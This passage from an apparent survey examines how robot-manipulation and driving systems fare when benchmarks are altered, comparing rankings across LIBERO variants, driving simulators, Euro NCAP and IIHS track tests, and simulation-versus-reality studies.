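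Newer models do better. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained the part of the model that produces movements before showing it any instructions, to keep it from learning to ignore them. The best version averaged 27 percent on the same two kinds of change. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used trial and error, without demonstrations, to train a general language model that can process images. The model reasons in words before each movement. It succeeded in 57.5 percent of runs with swapped positions and 57.4 percent with a new task, only about 17 points below its score on the original tasks.

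LIBERO-Plus scores have risen too. The best of the 2025 models scored 69.6 percent without training on the altered tasks, and *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8 percent. The gain is largest where the early models were weakest. With a changed starting state, no model in Fei and colleagues' comparison scored above 47 percent, and E0.5 reaches 84 percent. Learned robot control therefore need not be as brittle as it was in 2025, although E0.5 still fails about one altered task in nine.

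Some of the remaining failures happen because the robot chooses the wrong movement, although it can make the right one. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) nudged π0.5's movements towards the correct object while it worked, without changing the model itself. On LIBERO tasks outside the model's training, success rose from 5.3 to 20.6 percent. The model could already reach and grasp in those places, but without the nudges it usually headed for something else.

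The exact figures deserve some caution because they vary between papers. Tang and colleagues, using Zhou and colleagues' results, give π0.5 a success rate of 0.75 percent on a new task in a familiar scene, while Gökmen and colleagues report 26.0 percent for nominally the same change. Both figures are far below the model's 96.9 percent on LIBERO, so the main finding stands, but the model looks very different depending on which figure is quoted. Altered tests need to be set up as carefully as the originals, and they have had much less time to become standardized.

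### Whether the best model stays the best

The LIBERO results also allow a check on rankings. MachEmbodied-U0's report compares several models on both tests, mostly with scores copied from other teams' publications. Seven models appear in both lists:

| Model | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM-α | 99.3 | 69.2 |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 99.0 | 82.5 |
| ABot-M0 (original) | 98.6 | 80.5 |
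| ImageWAM | 98.4 | 83.1 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 51.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 84.4 |
| StarVLA | 96.6 | 74.1 |

The top model on each of the two benchmarks, LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, ranks second to last on the other. The rank correlation between them is about −0.1, on a scale from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, so a model's rank on LIBERO is practically useless for predicting its rank on LIBERO-Plus.

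In the 2025 results, by contrast, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.8 for the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested. OpenVLA and WorldVLA scored worst on both tests, and the same three closely related models scored best on both.

The contrast is most likely because the LIBERO scores have bunched together. In 2025 they ran from 76.5 to 97.6 percent, and a model that failed a quarter of the familiar tasks was usually weak on altered ones as well. The seven later models all score between 96.6 and 99.3 percent. Differences this small partly reflect chance and partly reflect how closely each model was tuned to the 40 tasks, so LIBERO can no longer rank the good models. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) uses LIBERO-Plus as its main evidence when comparing training methods because strong models all exceed 95 percent on the original. However, seven models with borrowed scores are a small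 sample, and the correlation could easily change as more are added.

A ranking can also reverse when the original scores are far apart. On LIBERO, π0.5 scores 96.9 percent and Tang and colleagues' model scores 74.4 percent. Both scores drop by 11 or 12 points on LIBERO-Plus, so π0.5 stays ahead. On LIBERO-PRO, however, π0.5 scores 53.3 percent, below the other model's 62.1 percent.

That last result depends on how the changes are weighted, so neither model can be called more robust without an operational profile. Tang and colleagues calculate LIBERO-PRO's average by giving equal weight to four changes. Two of them, reworded instructions and restyled objects, don't alter the movement the robot should make, and on these π0.5 averages about 96 percent against about 67 for its rival. On the other two, swapped positions and new tasks, it averages 11 percent against 57. From these figures, π0.5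 would be the better choice wherever swaps and new tasks make up less than about 38 percent of the changes the robot meets. A factory that repeats the same few jobs might prefer π0.5, but a household that gives a new order every day should prefer its rival.

### Driving in new towns and altered traffic

Driving researchers have changed their tests in the same way since at least 2017, when Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced the simulator CARLA in a paper of that name. They compared three kinds of driving software. One was a modular system with separate parts for seeing, planning and steering. The second had learned by imitating a driver, and the third by trial and error. The developers had one town to work with, and the testers then moved each system to a second town, or kept the town and changed the weather. These are the percentages of trips completed on the hardest task, which was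 to reach a destination among other cars and pedestrians:

| Conditions | Modular | Imitation | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original town and weather | 77 | 83 | 7 |
| New weather | 89 | 82 | 2 |
| New town | 24 | 38 | 2 |

New weather hardly lowered the success rates of the two better systems, but the new town cut them by more than half. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that this is because the training covered several kinds of weather but only one town. The three systems ranked in the same order in the new town, while in new weather the top two changed places, although by only a few points.

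A new town changes the buildings, road layout and textures all at once. Later tests change the traffic on roads the software already handles well. The nuPlan benchmark replays recorded city driving in simulation and lets the tested software steer, so its decisions affect what happens next. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) edited nuPlan scenes to make a harder benchmark called interPlan. They added roadworks, crash sites, jaywalkers and badly parked cars, and required lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A leading planner based on fixed rules scored over 90 out of 100 on nuPlan but only about 40 on interPlan. Planners that had learned from data could not drive these scenes safely either.

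Part of that drop reflects the difficulty of the cases rather than a failure to generalise. Overtaking a crashed car by using the oncoming lane is harder than following a clear road, even for a careful human driver. interPlan deliberately includes difficult cases, so its score reflects both novelty and difficulty.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) addresses this more directly by pairing each altered route with an ordinary one that matches it in other respects. It has 200 routes in CARLA and 17 new kinds of scenario, which change the appearance of objects, the layout of the road or the behaviour of other road users. The success rate of several leading driving models fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the altered routes. Some models drove into objects that were plainly visible in their lidar data, apparently because nothing of that shape had blocked the road in training. A harder manoeuvre can't explain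 these failures, because the ordinary routes also required stopping for obstacles.

Driving models can also ignore their inputs, as the robots did. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on questions about traffic scenes, with clear images, damaged images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers without an image, based on the question and general knowledge about traffic. If the usual answer to "What should the car do?" is "keep going", a model can score well without using the image.

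### Training on the altered test

Once researchers publish an altered test, developers can train on the same kinds of change. Fei and colleagues did this with the tools that had produced LIBERO-Plus. They generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its overall score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent.

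They describe this as greater robustness to *unseen* variations. The individual scenes were new, but the kinds of change were not. The robot had trained on hundreds of camera positions, so its test resembled its training roughly as closely as the old test resembled the old robot's training. Its 92.8 percent result is good evidence that it can cope with a moved camera, which is useful, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with a change missing from the training set, such as a scratched lens.

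Training on the altered test did not fix every listed weakness. When the starting state was changed, training raised the score only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. MachEmbodied-U0 and E0.5 score 76 and 84 percent under the same change without such training, so a better model helped far more than training on the altered test.

ABot-M0 is another case in which a score fell less when training had included the kind of variation used in the test. Ma and colleagues also trained it for a different set of simulated tasks, RoboTwin, with demonstrations in both tidy and randomised scenes. It succeeded in 85.9 percent of tidy scenes and 85.1 percent of randomised ones. The same design lost nearly 17 percentage points between LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, when its training contained no altered scenes. Ma and colleagues warn against taking the RoboTwin result as evidence that a model trained only on tidy scenes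 would cope with randomised ones.

Some researchers now distinguish models that trained on the altered tests from those that didn't. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) marks the model that trained on LIBERO-Plus in its results table and excludes it when naming the best performer. Others have made new alterations, such as the ten kinds of change in the benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026). Its developers have already trained π0.5 on a mix of 800 altered and 800 ordinary demonstrations. Each new version can reveal weaknesses until developers train on it, which in this field seems to happen within months.

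Holding back whole tasks or whole kinds of change from training is a better way to learn whether a system has gained a general skill. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on a growing number of simulated tasks, then tested them on tasks left out of training. Success on the unseen tasks rose as the training tasks became more varied, especially when those tasks required different strategies. Models that were also trained to estimate how promising each action was improved more on new tasks than models trained only to copy their own successful attempts.

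## Track experiments that change the test

Track experiments use real sensors and brakes, which avoids the doubts about simulated ones, but their runs are slow and expensive. One track study of pedestrian clothing included 167 runs with three cars, compared with the 10,030 altered robot tasks in LIBERO-Plus.

In these experiments, testers changed the scenery, the target or the speed and checked whether the vehicles still braked. All but one of the vehicles whose type is known were production cars, and their makers had strong reason to know the standard tests well.

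### Small changes to Euro NCAP's tests

Euro NCAP spent three years preparing the robustness layers in its 2026 rating, which carry about a tenth of the score in the tests that use them. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, describe early research on four vehicles, which they call A to D. In one baseline test, an adult dummy crosses the road from the far side. In the other, the car approaches a stationary dummy car squarely from behind. The testers repeated these tests with about twenty changes:

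- objects on or near the road, such as a speed bump, traffic cones, a parked car or a car stopped in the opposite direction
- a pedestrian in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, one whose legs did not swing, one jogging on the spot, two people together, or a cyclist partly hiding the pedestrian
- the dummy car turned by 45, 135 or 180 degrees
- a gentle weave in the tested car's own path, of about 0.2 or 0.4 metres.

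Few of these changes would trouble an attentive driver. Cars that did well in the standard tests generally also coped with moderate changes in speed and point of impact, but not when they had much less time to react. In one of the hard cases, a pedestrian came out from behind an obstruction, on course to be hit a quarter of the way across the car's front.

Changes to the target's speed, heading or starting position caused large drops in performance more often than changes to the scenery. But for some vehicles, adding a parked car to a simple test with a crossing cyclist, placing a few cones along the car's path, or covering part of a pedestrian with an object could greatly reduce braking, even if the system scored highly without these changes. Lane-keeping systems were less affected, and did worse mainly when the testers moved the point of impact with another vehicle, especially an oncoming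 one, so that the system had to detect that vehicle earlier.

The results varied between vehicles, and Palao and colleagues published them only as four colour bands. Each band gives the share of runs in which a change made performance worse: none, fewer than half, more than half, or all. The bands do not show how many runs there were or how much worse the car performed. A car that braked slightly late every time would get the same colour as one that hit the dummy at full speed every time. Palao and colleagues call the research exploratory, and some of the changes never became part of the rating. Palao made a stronger claim to Auto Express, a British car magazine, saying that little variations have "a tremendous effect" on driver-assistance systems.

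A related Swedish project, VERDAS, ranked the causes differently. *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, a summary from Vinnova, the innovation agency that funded the project, reports that changes to the environment had the highest impact on tests with crossing pedestrians. For more detail on pedestrian tests, Palao and colleagues refer readers to *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues. That paper mentions track tests of three production systems but leaves the results to the project's final report. We can't tell which ranking is right without figures for the same changes on the same cars.

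The categories also overlap. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues fitted a saloon with a camera and a radar of the kind used in production cars, and measured how well each tracked the target. Euro NCAP counts a change of heading as a test of how the car decides what to do, but it also made the camera detect distant targets less often and misjudge how far away nearer ones were. Darkness affected the camera much more, while the radar's results changed little. Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating their control software, without fitting more accurate sensors.

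The added objects are common in real crash scenes. Petersson and colleagues tabulated 140 crashes, mostly from Germany and Sweden, in which a car hit a pedestrian crossing its path. In 124 there were posts, fences, bins or similar objects nearby, and in 67 something wholly or partly blocked the view just before the pedestrian stepped out. The cases are not a random sample, but only a few resembled the idealised setting of the standard tests. Pedestrians at a crossing in Norway stepped out from many positions and at many angles, unlike a dummy that crosses at a right angle.

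### What the pedestrian wears

Reflective strips on the wrists, knees and ankles help drivers recognise a person at night, because the strips move in the pattern of someone walking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body that rates new cars, examined whether such clothing also helps automatic emergency braking (AEB).

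The test cars were a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all small SUVs from the 2023 model year. Each approached a crossing at 40 km/h at night while an adult dummy walked out from the near or far side. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Street lighting at the crossing averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux, and US federal guidance recommends 20. The cars used their low beams, except in two extra conditions with high beams, black clothing and no street lighting.

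The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88 percent of 59, and the Forester in 2 percent of 53 (one run). The CX-5 still slowed more than the CR-V, by an average of 41 percent against 22 percent. The table shows the average reduction in speed with low beams. Where a cell has three figures, they are for 0, 10 and 20 lux.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
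|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None at 0 lux, some at 10 and 20 | 30%, 31%, 84% | 100% |
| White | None at 0 lux, over 40% at 10 and 20 | About 34% at all levels | 100% |
| Black with reflective jacket | None | 53%, 58%, 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | None | None | 100% in all but one run |

The official ratings were little help in predicting this. Carrier Management (2025), a news site for insurance executives, reports that IIHS had given the Forester its top night rating, "superior", and the CR-V "advanced". It had not rated the CX-5 at night. The CR-V collided in five runs out of six, more than a buyer could reasonably have expected from an "advanced" car. The dummies in IIHS's standard tests wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a rating is evidence only of how a car responds to people dressed that way.

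Clothing does not explain all of those collisions. With low beams and no street lighting, the CR-V failed to slow even for the dummy in plain black, so the strips could not worsen its performance. The effect of clothing is much clearer in the CX-5 at 20 lux, which slowed by 84 percent for the dummy in black but not at all when strips were added. More light made a large difference to the CX-5 when the dummy wore black but hardly any when it wore white.

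Each car went through 26 conditions, with up to three runs in each. Kidd and Spivey stopped early if two runs in a row gave a clear result, so the average was about two runs. That is enough to show that a failure is common but not that it is rare. Assuming two independent runs in each of the six conditions with strips, the absence of braking in all twelve would put the chance of braking below about 22 percent. By the same reasoning, the Forester, with one collision in 53 runs, could still have a collision rate of nearly 9 percent over this mix of conditions.

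Kidd and Spivey do not know why the strips made two of the systems fail. They suggest that the software may have detected separate bright segments instead of a whole person. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, but usually on bright material, which might keep the human outline intact. The study did not include such material. Kidd and Spivey suspect that makers design their software too narrowly because the tests use standard dummies, and they recommend that testing organisations vary the dummies' clothes.

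### A harder test when every car has top marks

IIHS has also replaced the test it used to rate how well cars avoid hitting the vehicle in front. The original test ran at 12 and 25 mph because automatic emergency braking was fairly new when IIHS designed the test. By the time IIHS dropped it at the end of 2022, every car tested was earning the top rating (IIHS, 2024), so buyers could no longer use the rating to compare cars.

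The new test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph. A car needs about three times as much distance to brake to a stop from 43 mph as from 25. The targets are now a dummy car, a dummy motorcycle and a real lorry trailer. For the trailer, IIHS assesses only the collision warning, and the test driver steers away. Braking counts for two thirds of the score. Warnings count for one third and earn points if they come at least 2.1 seconds before the expected impact.

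Of the first ten small SUVs in the new test, only the Forester got the top rating, "good". Two were rated "acceptable", three "marginal" and four "poor". The Forester avoided the dummy car at every speed and the motorcycle at 31 and 37 mph. At 43 mph it hit the motorcycle after slowing by an average of 30 mph. The CR-V did almost as well but did not slow consistently for the motorcycle at 43 mph.

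The fall in these ten cars' ratings comes mostly from a higher standard and doesn't show that their old marks were undeserved. IIHS says that even the marginal cars performed better than the old test required for its highest rating. One of them, the Ford Escape, avoided both dummies at 31 mph but lost points because its warnings came too late. The old top rating accurately reflected braking for a car at low speed, but buyers couldn't use it to tell which systems would also work at 43 mph.

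Comparing targets at the same speed gives better evidence of a failure to generalise, because speed cannot explain a difference in braking. At 31 mph, the Chevrolet Equinox slowed modestly for the dummy car and hardly at all for the motorcycle. A motorcycle is narrower and harder to detect, but braking is at least as important when a driver approaches one from behind.

The three SUVs in the clothing study are among the ten, which allows a small check on whether the two tests rank cars the same way. The Forester comes first in both, but the other two swap places. The CR-V is well ahead in the new test, where it is rated "acceptable" and the CX-5 "poor", but in the clothing study the CX-5 lost almost twice as much speed on average as the CR-V.

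### The Swiss Re campaign

The reinsurer Swiss Re ran a broader set of track tests over eight months in 2023, at a Euro NCAP accredited proving ground in Germany. *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) compares the AEB of twelve production models and one prototype. Luminar, a lidar maker, funded the study, and the prototype was the only vehicle that relied on lidar alone. According to the paper, Luminar had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

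Swiss Re chose its scenarios from accident records, based on how often they happen and how much harm they cause. Many resemble Euro NCAP's but use higher speeds. For instance, Swiss Re tested approaches to a stationary car at 55 to 125 km/h, while Euro NCAP tested them at 10 to 80 km/h. Swiss Re also ran many tests in darkness that Euro NCAP ran only by day, and added targets such as a scooter, a child's ride-on car, a pallet and a tyre.

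The prototype came first both at avoiding cars and at avoiding pedestrians and cyclists. Swiss Re had picked the production models because it expected them to be among the safest, but one scored zero for avoiding other cars and two others scored zero for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists. None of the twelve scored any points for the pallet or the tyre.

Di Lillo and colleagues attribute the zeros for objects to bodies such as Euro NCAP not testing for them. That is plausible, but makers also have a good reason to avoid braking hard for everything lying on a motorway, since the car would sometimes brake for a harmless piece of cardboard with a lorry close behind. The results do not show which explanation is right, and both may be.

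The same runs also produced different rankings when Di Lillo and colleagues weighted the scenarios by American instead of European accident statistics. For pedestrians and cyclists, the car they call ID 9 fell from second of thirteen with European weights to eighth with American ones, while ID 4 rose from eighth to second. A track ranking therefore depends partly on which region's roads it is meant to represent, although the prototype stayed first with both sets of weights.

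Several features of the method make the exact scores uncertain. Di Lillo and colleagues had only one valid run per setting, so they could not test whether differences were statistically significant. Testers raised the speed in steps until a car failed to respond, then counted all higher speeds as failures without trying them. They also counted a night test as failed if the car had not responded in daylight. In about 43 percent of the tests, a professional driver steered away to avoid damage, and the team calculated the speed at which the car would have hit the target. The paper gives only relative scores, from a formula that Swiss Re keeps private, so a car that scored half as high as another might still be fairly safe.

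The prototype's lead calls for particular caution because it was not yet a product, and its developers may not have tuned it to avoid unnecessary braking. A maker preparing the same system for sale might have to make it brake less readily, and it would then do worse on the track.

### From the track to the road

None of these experiments can show how common such weaknesses are. Two of the three cars in the clothing study did not respond to the reflective strips. Even if the three had been chosen at random from all models on sale, the share of models with this weakness could be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. They were not chosen at random, and their makers have had time to change the software since.

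The testers also chose many of the changes because they expected them to be hard for the systems. Palao and colleagues list the ability to challenge current systems as one of three criteria for selecting variations, alongside relevance to real crashes and the feasibility of repeating the test. The average loss over such a list would overstate the loss to expect on an ordinary street. Knowing that a particular car fails when cones stand beside the road is still useful, since a driver may well meet cones in everyday driving.

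Results with dummies may not hold for people. Makers train their sensors' software on real people and vehicles, and a standard dummy works because its designers matched its shape and reflectivity to a person's. Perez and colleagues left changes of appearance out of their own track tests because they could not guarantee that sensors would still recognise an altered dummy as a person. The CX-5 might therefore have braked for a worker wearing the strips even though it did not brake for a dummy wearing them. The Forester stopped for the same dummy in all but one run, so the strips did not make it unrecognisable to every system. Testers could partly check this by having real people in the same clothes walk past a parked car and recording whether its software detects them.

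Neither the clothing study nor the Swiss Re campaign measured false braking. A car that braked for every shadow would pass all their tests but endanger the vehicles behind it. A full comparison would add runs in which the car should keep going, such as when a person in reflective clothing is standing safely on the pavement.

Even a repeatable drop in AEB performance on the track does not directly predict how much crashes will increase on the road. AEB matters only when the driver has not braked in time, and reflective strips make that less likely by helping drivers see the pedestrian sooner. If the system then fails, the pedestrian is usually no worse off than in front of a car without AEB, unless the driver has come to rely on it. A driverless car has no driver to brake, so the same failure would be much more serious.

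The effect on crashes also depends on how often the condition occurs. Suppose that AEB would prevent 40 of every 100 pedestrian deaths if it worked equally well in all conditions, and that 2 of the 100 victims were wearing reflective strips. A system that never responded to pedestrians wearing strips would still prevent about 39 deaths. But nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark, so a system that worked only in daylight would prevent about 10. On the track, either weakness would appear as a car that drives into the dummy without slowing.

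## Comparisons between offline scores, simulation, track and road

Developers usually try new driving software on recorded data first, then in simulation, then on a track, and only then on public roads. Each step costs more than the last and is closer to real use. Researchers check whether a cheaper test predicts the result of a more expensive one by putting the same systems through both and comparing the scores.

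Researchers can compare a cheaper test, such as simulation, with a more realistic one, such as road driving, in two ways. Scoring many systems on both tests shows whether the cheaper test identifies the better systems. Running one system through the same scenes on both shows whether the cheaper test identifies the scenes that system handles badly. A test can do one without the other. For example, a simulator might rank ten cars correctly but misidentify the junctions each one handles badly.

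### Recorded driving against simulated driving

In an open-loop test, the software plans a path from a recording of a real drive, but the car never follows that path. In a closed-loop test, the car moves as the software directs, so the software's next input depends on what the car has just done, and small errors can build up. For example, a car that drives slightly too slowly may miss a green light that the recorded driver caught, and face different traffic from then on.

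The oldest open-loop scores measure the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. A plan that runs a metre too far left gets the same score as one that runs a metre too far right, even if a lorry is parked on the right. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks the plan against rules instead. It takes the software's plan for the next four seconds and works out what would happen if the car followed it while the other vehicles moved as they did in the recording. The score for each scene is

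no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

A plan that leaves the road therefore scores zero, however comfortable the ride.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for eight driving systems on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

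| System | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM rank | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
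| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

Rank correlation uses only the order of the systems. With n systems and no ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. With eight systems, a correlation above about 0.74 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The older distance scores did much worse. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score across seven systems. A useful measure would have a strongly negative correlation, since smaller errors should go with better driving. The figures in their table give about −0.14 instead, but with so few systems neither value is significantly different from zero.

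The 0.90 rank correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive depends heavily on the three weakest systems, which come last in the same order on both tests. Among the top five, the correlation is only 0.6, so NAVSIM is much less useful for choosing between two good systems than the 0.90 suggests. The same model's Bench2Drive score can also vary by about five points between runs, which is more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt.

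SafeDrive's rank changes the most between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. It has the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but comes fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which they say is penalized for slowness in the closed-loop test. That explanation is doubtful, because they also write that the scoring protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

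Of NAVSIM's subscores, progress along the route had the highest rank correlation with the driving score, at 0.83. The correlation for the collision-avoidance subscore was only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. The driving score is also a rough measure of safety, since a car that hits another vehicle and then finishes its route still gets 60 out of 100. The study therefore doesn't establish that NAVSIM predicts even simulated crashes.

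### More planners, and a test in between

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of 83 planners, the software components that choose a car's path. It uses a test designed to be as quick as an open-loop one but also to check whether a car recovers from its own mistakes. The test first scores the planner's four-second plan from a real recorded scene. It then places the car at several positions it might have reached by the end of those four seconds, using camera images generated in advance, and scores a new plan from each. Scores from the positions closest to where the first plan would have taken the car count most.

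Cao and colleagues compared these scores with closed-loop results from the nuPlan simulator. Their method had an R² of 0.8, so a straight line fitted to the scores accounts for 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop results. The best open-loop method reached 0.7, and distance error had almost no correlation with closed-loop results. Their method needed a sixth as many simulated steps as the closed-loop test.

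The 83 planners are variants of a few basic designs, and some are crude baselines that continue the car's current motion. Including very bad planners makes a high correlation easier to get. For this comparison, the planners received the true positions of the objects around them, so the result doesn't cover perception errors.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found weaker agreement between offline scores and simulation for software that drives from camera and lidar data. They tested 82 variants of one design on 36 long routes in CARLA. Two offline scores recommended by earlier researchers had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with CARLA's driving score. NAVSIM's score also predicted driving results less well than it had on nuPlan.

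Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times on the same input with random parts of its network switched off and recording how much its outputs varied. Using several separately trained models instead raised the correlation to 0.80. Weighting errors this way makes sense because most recorded driving is uneventful, so the few moments when an error would matter have little effect on an ordinary average.

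The usefulness of an open-loop score also depends on which systems it compares. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as models of one family grew, but the relationship did not hold between families. A company could reasonably use such a curve to track versions of its own software, but a regulator could not use it to compare two companies. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for recent planners, even in photorealistic simulators.

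All these comparisons check one computer test against another. Closed-loop simulation is the more realistic of the two, but its sensors and tyres are simulated and its other drivers follow a program. Software can also learn habits that only help in the simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of Bench2Drive's scoring, cites work showing that some models steer towards the route markers they are given, so part of their apparent skill comes from a shortcut. A rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive is good evidence that a test predicts Bench2Drive rankings, but showing that it predicts performance on the road requires separate evidence.

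### Simulation against the track

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead testers. It can miss failures that happen in reality, which the paper calls false confidence, and a dangerous car can end up on the road as a result. It can also produce failures that don't happen in reality. The paper calls these false alarms, and they waste engineers' time.

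Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They simulated a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped out, hesitated in the road and then walked on. The car ran Apollo, open-source driving software. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before stopping, and the length of the hesitation. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which is close to contact at the front bumper.

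About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the real track with a dummy: two that had been unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. They completed 23 runs on the track.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
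| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

By this count, three of eight simulated failures were false alarms and one of fifteen simulated passes gave false confidence. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1 percent of the time, so the simulation had some predictive value. It also made finding failures more efficient. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. If only 2 percent of randomly chosen runs were unsafe on the track too, testing them would have found an average of 0.5 failures per day.

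One of the fifteen track runs of cases that had passed in simulation was unsafe. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation of the same case. One failure in fifteen is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28 percent. Repeated track runs of a single case produced minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, so one simulated run could not have matched them all.

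Fremont and colleagues then fed the values recorded on the track back into the simulator. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Five simulations with identical settings also differed from each other. Looking for the causes of the unsafe track runs, the team found that the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the one collision. In most of the other unsafe runs, it had switched back and forth between yielding and driving on.

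This was one scenario with one version of one system, and both simulators and driving software have improved since. But comparisons of the same test in simulation and on a physical car are still uncommon. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Three quarters proposed ways to reduce it, most often by making scenarios, other road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, the software's behaviour, the vehicle's motion and safety outcomes. Without more than one kind, it is hard to know whether a more realistic image makes the test result more accurate, because the simulated car can still brake better than a real one would.

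### Comparing the same scenes in simulation and reality

If simulated and real results rise and fall together from scene to scene, testers can use simulation to get more out of a few real runs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with n scenes that have both a real result F and a simulated result G, and k further scenes with only a simulated result. Their estimate of average real performance is

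average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + average of βG over the k extra scenes

The first average corrects for the simulator's bias and the second brings in the additional data. The number β sets how much the simulation counts. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate, compared with using the n real results alone, shrinks by the factor

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. If ρ is zero, the simulations add nothing. If ρ is 1 and there are very many of them, almost all the uncertainty goes.

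Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, tried this on real drives through junctions and bends. The correlation was above 0.9 for two measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. At junctions, 138 paired scenes gave as precise an estimate of the distance to the nearest vehicle as 807 real scenes alone would have.

They then tried the method on a four-legged robot, comparing how accurately the robot kept to a commanded speed in simulation and in reality. The correlation over 200 pairs was 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance by only about 0.3 percent. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to about 0.62, but the reduction in variance was still much smaller than for the car.

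The driving simulator's test was easier because each scene was rebuilt from a recording of the same drive, with the same driving software in control. If the simulated car follows roughly the same path as the real one, its distance to the vehicle ahead will be about the same. The high correlation is good evidence that the reconstruction works, but weaker evidence about what happens when new software takes the car somewhere the recorded car never went.

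*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) comes closer to that case because it compares different versions of the software. The company behind it tested six versions of its driving model in a simulator that generates traffic scenes, and then in real vehicles. According to the paper, the six ranked in the same order for both hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The minus sign presumably means that higher simulator scores went with fewer hazards on the road. With only six versions, a correlation of magnitude 0.84 is compatible with a true magnitude anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 1. The company also built both the simulator and the models.

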